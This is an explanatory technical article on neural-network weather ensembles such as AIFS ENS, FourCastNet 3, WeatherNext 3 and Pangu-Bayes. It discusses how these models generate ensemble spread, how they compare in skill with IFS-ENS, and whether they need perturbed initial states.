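ECMWF turned AIFS-CRPS into its operational ensemble, AIFS ENS. At every six-hour step, the model draws random numbers for each point of an internal grid, which has about 40,000 points. A small network processes these numbers and uses them to adjust the layers of the main network. In each layer, the model first rescales the internal values $h$ to a standard range, then multiplies and shifts them by amounts that depend on the noise $\xi$:

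$$h' = \gamma(\xi)\,\frac{h-\bar{h}}{s_h}+\beta(\xi)$$

Training determines the functions $\gamma$ and $\beta$, which control how strongly the noise affects the forecast in a given weather situation. Lang and colleagues first trained the network on single six-hour steps, then lengthened the forecasts to 72 hours. Scoring the longer forecasts matters because the spread has to be right after several steps as well as after one.

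Even the AIFS ENS control member includes this noise. *AIFS ENS becomes operational* (Lang and Magnusson, 2025) explains that the control starts from the unperturbed analysis but is otherwise another random draw, so there is no particular reason to consider it the most likely forecast. The IFS control run, by contrast, uses both an unperturbed analysis and an unperturbed model.

FourCastNet 3 takes smooth random fields as an extra input. Bonev and colleagues began training with 16 members and the usual CRPS, because the fair version sometimes made early training unstable, and later switched to the fair version with fewer members. In the final stage they used mirrored pairs, in which one member receives the other's noise multiplied by −1, and they report that this improved the forecasts. But the fair CRPS assumes independent members. With normally distributed errors and a symmetrical response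 to the noise, four members in two mirrored pairs would score best with about 36% too much spread.

### Making each member a coherent weather map

A CRPS calculated separately at every grid point does not test whether an ensemble member is realistic as a whole. Suppose the same front determines the temperature in two neighbouring towns, so that both will be at 8°C or both at 18°C, with equal probability. A network that sampled each town's temperature independently would have the best achievable expected CRPS in each town, but half its members would put 8°C next to 18°C. Scoring the average temperature of the two towns would reveal the error, because those members average 13°C, while the real average is always 8°C or 18°C.

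Bonev and colleagues applied this idea at all scales by adding the CRPS of each wave in the weather pattern to the loss. The ensemble members of their model, FourCastNet 3, stayed realistically sharp for 60 days, without GraphCast's blur or a build-up of small-scale noise.

In the first AIFS-CRPS experiments, small errors accumulated from one forecast step to the next and made smooth pressure patterns wiggly at long lead times. Lang and colleagues reduced these errors by having the network add its predicted change to a coarsened copy of the previous state. The current version of AIFS ENS no longer needs this step. *Implementation of AIFS v2*, by Clare, Hahner and colleagues, reports that a loss covering several spatial scales replaced it and reduced the artefacts.

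### Varying the network itself

WeatherNext 2 also uses noise to adjust its layers, but it draws one short list of random numbers for the whole globe at each step. Each draw changes the function that the network applies everywhere, much like switching to a slightly different model. Google DeepMind calls this design a functional generative network. The noise represents uncertainty that remains even for a well-trained network. To represent uncertainty about what the network should have learned, Google DeepMind trained four networks separately and combined their forecasts, as Mahesh and colleagues did with 29 networks.

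WeatherNext 3 (Rasp, Babenko and colleagues, 2026) uses only two separately trained networks and makes up for the smaller number with dropout, which switches off a random part of a network. During training, all members of an ensemble have the same parts switched off, so the network cannot use dropout to produce the spread that the CRPS rewards. In a real forecast, each member has different parts switched off, which adds spread. The ensemble needs this extra spread because a network fits its training data better than new weather, so a spread that matches its training errors is too small for new weather.

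A global noise vector helps a member change coherently across the map, but it can also introduce faults across the whole map. In WeatherNext 3's forecasts for weather stations, one member can be warmer than the ensemble mean everywhere. When a new vector replaces the old one six hours later, the temperature may jump from one hour to the next. The rain forecasts also contain hexagonal patterns from the internal grid. Rasp and colleagues found that the probabilities at individual locations were largely free of these faults, so the faults matter mainly to someone who follows one member through time or feeds it into another model.

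### FuXi-ENS and learned perturbations

FuXi-ENS perturbs the atmospheric state, as traditional ensembles do, but uses a neural network that learns the perturbations. It adds them to the analysis and again throughout the forecast, in patterns that depend on the day's weather (Hu, Xiong and colleagues, 2025, *Resolving sources of uncertainty in AI weather forecasting*).

Their own model, Pangu-Bayes, gives a concrete example of such a scheme. At each six-hour step, a small network takes the two latest states and estimates a mean $\mu_t$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_t$ for the perturbation of every variable at every place. The model then draws a perturbation $\eta_t$ and adds it to the state:

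$$\eta_t\sim N(\mu_t,\sigma_t^2), \qquad \tilde{x}_t=x_t+\eta_t$$

Hu and colleagues trained this network together with the forecast model, using the fair CRPS. A perturbation that decays too quickly or grows in the wrong place worsens the score, so training can correct it. Breeding and singular vectors have no such feedback from forecast outcomes. But perturbations added later in the forecast must represent both analysis error and uncertainty that arises during the forecast, which stochastic physics represents in a physics-based ensemble.

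### Skill compared with IFS-ENS

By the end of 2024, neural ensembles had overtaken IFS-ENS on most measures of the weather above the ground. The table shows approximate percentage improvements in forecast scores for these variables.

| Comparison | Test period | Improvement |
|---|---|---|
| AIFS-CRPS over IFS-ENS | February–September 2024 | 5–20% |
| First version of AIFS ENS over IFS-ENS | March 2024–February 2025 | Up to 25% |
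| WeatherNext 3 over WeatherNext 2 | 2024 | 5% |
| WeatherNext 3 over the second version of AIFS ENS | 1 July–11 August 2026 | 10% in the first week |

Lang and Magnusson found that the first version of AIFS ENS was better than IFS-ENS for temperature near the ground at all lead times, and for rain in the first half of the 15-day forecast. IFS-ENS was better for wind near the ground and for some conditions at high altitude. When Storm Hans brought up to 446 mm of rain in a day to the southern Alps in April 2025, both ensembles gave early signs of an extreme event but predicted too little rain. AIFS ENS underpredicted it more, probably because its grid points are about 30 km apart, compared with 9 km for IFS-ENS.

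Rasp and colleagues estimate that the 5% gain over WeatherNext 2 amounts to about six hours of lead time. WeatherNext 2 was little more than a year old, while weather forecasting has traditionally gained about a day of lead time per decade. The 10% lead over AIFS ENS is less certain because it was measured over six weeks of one summer and the two models were scored against slightly different versions of ECMWF's analysis.

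WeatherNext 3 also outperformed IFS-ENS at weather stations outside its training data, where its CRPS for short-range temperature forecasts was up to 40% lower. Part of this advantage comes from training on station measurements, which in effect corrects the model's forecasts for local conditions. The IFS forecasts in the comparison were corrected only for altitude, though weather services routinely correct their forecasts for individual stations.

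Models with better scores did not always have the right spread. AIFS-CRPS had too much spread outside the tropics for several variables, and its spread matched its error less well than IFS-ENS's did. Bonev and colleagues found that GenCast mostly had too much spread as well. WeatherNext 3 had too little spread in the intensity and size of tropical cyclones, and less than WeatherNext 2. Rasp and colleagues suspect that its larger network fits the cyclones in its training data too closely. WeatherNext 3's rain probabilities were more reliable than those of WeatherNext 2 and IFS-ENS when judged against satellite estimates of rainfall.

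### What the centres run in late 2026

ECMWF has run the second version of AIFS ENS since 12 May 2026. According to ECMWF's *AIFS ENS v2*, the model produces a 51-member ensemble of 15-day forecasts four times a day. This version also predicts ocean waves and tropical cyclone tracks. On the same day, ECMWF stopped its experimental runs of Aurora, FourCastNet, GraphCast and Pangu-Weather, which other organisations had developed.

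Google runs WeatherNext 3 operationally with 64 members and starts a new 15-day forecast every hour. Hourly starts are possible because the model takes recent satellite images as input along with the analysis, which ECMWF updates only every six hours. The hourly updates added two to three hours of lead time to rain forecasts.

The US weather service launched its neural and hybrid ensembles in December 2025. The hybrid ensemble combines neural and physics-based members, which can add spread where the two kinds of model make different errors. Neither kind can provide this spread alone. If both kinds start from the same analysis, errors in that analysis would remain.

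### Do these models need perturbed initial states?

A probabilistic network can produce an ensemble from one analysis, so perturbing the analysis is optional. FourCastNet 3 starts all its members from the same state. So does WeatherNext Cyclones, which has almost the same design and training as WeatherNext 2.

The members of the first AIFS ENS started from the perturbed states of IFS-ENS, including the singular-vector perturbations, according to ECMWF's *Machine Learning Process for AIFS ENS*. Accounts of the current version differ. ECMWF lists the unperturbed IFS analysis as the model's initial condition, while Rasp and colleagues write that 50 members start from perturbed states and only the control starts from the unperturbed analysis. ECMWF's entry may refer only to the control.

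Results from FourCastNet 3 give some reason to think perturbations are still useful. In forecasts for 2020, its 50 members had slightly too much spread for up to a day, too little from about 24 to 200 hours, and close to the right amount after that. Bonev and colleagues suggest that the lack of initial uncertainty may explain why FourCastNet 3 had less spread than the IFS, and that bred vectors might help.

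They did not test this explanation, and it only partly fits the timing. If missing initial perturbations were the whole cause, the shortage of spread should be greatest at the start, but FourCastNet 3 had too much spread then. Its early spread may lie partly in patterns that do not grow. The total spread would then be large enough at first but fall behind the error over the next few days, as it does in a physics-based model with random noise. Perturbations in growing patterns could correct the later shortage, even though they would add to the excess on the first day.

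By contrast, AIFS ENS had too much spread with the IFS perturbations. According to ECMWF, this lasted from day two to day eight for the temperature about 1.5 km up. Lang and Magnusson suspect that the singular vectors cause the excess. ECMWF adds these vectors because the IFS would otherwise have too little spread, but AIFS ENS has smaller errors and so needs less spread. Lang and colleagues say that first tests with a different perturbation size improved reliability, but they give no figures.

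The two models differ in too many ways for this comparison to settle the question. A clean test would run the same network with no perturbations, reduced perturbations and full perturbations, and compare the spread with the error in each case. All the ensembles would need the same number of members.

Even well-chosen perturbations can degrade a network's forecasts if they give the analysis properties that were absent from the training data. Clare and colleagues found that temperature errors near the ground rose by up to 20% when the first version of AIFS started from the analyses of a new IFS version. Updating the whole analysis system changes the input more than a typical perturbation does, but the example shows how closely a network can depend on the properties of its input.

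Newer designs make the choice harder. WeatherNext 3 also uses satellite images, so perturbing only the analysis could put a storm in a different place from where the images show it. An ECMWF prototype forecasts directly from observations, so it has no analysis to perturb. Its developers could add noise to the observations, as centres do in an ensemble of data assimilations, or rely on the network to learn the initial uncertainty.

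### Counting the initial error twice

A network trained on analyses may already have learned their uncertainty. Similar analyses in the training data lead to different outcomes, partly because the true states behind them differed, and CRPS training fits the ensemble's spread to that range of outcomes. Training cannot separate the uncertainty in the analyses from the effect of motions that the data leave out.

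Let $a$ be the variance of the analysis error, $g$ the factor by which the error grows, and $q$ the variance from all other sources. If growth is linear, an ideal network that starts from one analysis and an ideal network with a perturbed input have the variances

$$\text{one analysis: } g^2a+q, \qquad \text{perturbed input: } 2g^2a+q$$

With $a=1$, $g=2$ and $q=1$, the perturbation raises the spread from the correct 2.2 to 3.0, an excess of 34%. If the analysis puts the cold front one typical error past the dividing line, an ideal probabilistic network gives the correct 16% chance that the front has stalled and left the city at 18°C. If a forecaster also perturbs the front's position by the typical error, the forecast chance rises to 24%. If the analysis puts the front two typical errors past the line, the perturbation more than triples the forecast chance, from the correct 2.3% to 7.9%.

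In practice, perturbing a network's input probably counts only part of the initial error twice. The later analysis in a training example depends partly on a short forecast from the earlier one, so an error over a poorly observed ocean can persist in both. The two states then look consistent, and the network learns too little about that error. Perturbing the input can add the missing uncertainty. A centre that does this should choose the size of the perturbations by how much spread is missing, even if that makes them smaller than the analysis error.

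The same double counting can occur inside a forecast without any perturbation. After the first step, each member is a definite possible state of the atmosphere. If the network treats that state as another imperfect analysis, it adds the initial uncertainty again at every step. An extra input partly protects AIFS-CRPS against this by marking whether a step starts from an analysis or from the network's own output. Training on 72-hour forecasts also penalises any excess uncertainty that builds up.

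Another solution is to perturb the analysis during training, so that the network learns to add only the remaining uncertainty. Alexe and colleagues did this in an early version of AIFS-CRPS, starting its four training members from different states in ERA5's ensemble of data assimilations. For the later version, Lang and colleagues started all training members from the same ERA5 analysis and added perturbations only in the forecasts.

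They write that training on perturbed initial conditions should in principle help a network separate initial uncertainty from model uncertainty. This works only if the training perturbations have the right size and pattern and the real forecasts use similar ones. The early version did not fully meet the second condition, because its real-time forecasts were to start from IFS states that also contained singular-vector perturbations. If the training perturbations are too small, the network compensates with its own noise, and the total spread can then be right even though the split between initial and model uncertainty is wrong.

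### Separating uncertainty in the state from uncertainty in the model

Pangu-Bayes is an attempt to keep the two sources apart. Instead of one fixed value for each parameter of the forecast network, it has a normal distribution of values. Hu and colleagues draw eight versions of the network from these distributions and run each with six sequences of state perturbations, which gives 48 members. For any forecast quantity $Y$, the variance then splits into

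$$\mathrm{Var}(Y)=E_\theta\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid\theta)\big]+\mathrm{Var}_\theta\big(E[Y\mid\theta]\big)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the parameters of one version. The first term is the average variance among forecasts from the same version, which comes from the state perturbations. The second is the variance between the averages of the versions. If one version forecasts 14 and 18°C and another forecasts 18 and 22°C, each term is 4 and the total variance is 8.

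Each version's average covers only six forecasts, so it still contains some random variation from the state perturbations. The formula Hu and colleagues use does not subtract this variation, so their estimate of model uncertainty includes, on average, one-sixth of the state uncertainty.

One ensemble for tropical cyclones in 2023 used only state perturbations, and another used only parameter variation. State perturbations gave the lower track error for at least one start time in 69 of 88 storms (78%). Parameter variation gave the lower intensity error at least once in 58 storms (66%).

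These counts are weak evidence. If the two ensembles were equally good, each would win about half the time, so a storm with two independent start times would pass the test 75% of the time. Hu and colleagues started forecasts twice a day, and most storms last long enough for more than two starts. They also report that state perturbations lowered the track error by 29%, but only among forecasts selected because state perturbations did better on track and parameter variation did better on intensity. They acknowledge that, because of this selection, the figure does not apply to storms in general.

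The proposed pattern is still physically plausible. State perturbations can change the winds that steer a storm, while its intensity depends more on small processes near the core that the model represents poorly. On average across the selected forecasts, varying the parameters spread the tracks further apart than perturbing the state did at most lead times, but it also gave larger track errors.

For ordinary weather in 2022, Pangu-Bayes performed best on temperature near the ground in the first few days. WeatherNext's design generally did better at longer lead times, and Pangu-Bayes's wind forecasts had too little spread at several of those lead times.

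Hu and colleagues caution that their model's division of uncertainty into state and model parts is not a unique division of the real uncertainty. One reason is that the training score, CRPS, depends on the combined ensemble. A state variance of 3 and a model variance of 1 can give the same CRPS as the reverse, so a good score does not show that either part is right. Hu and colleagues propose connecting the learned perturbations to an ensemble of data assimilations, which would provide a separate estimate of the analysis error.
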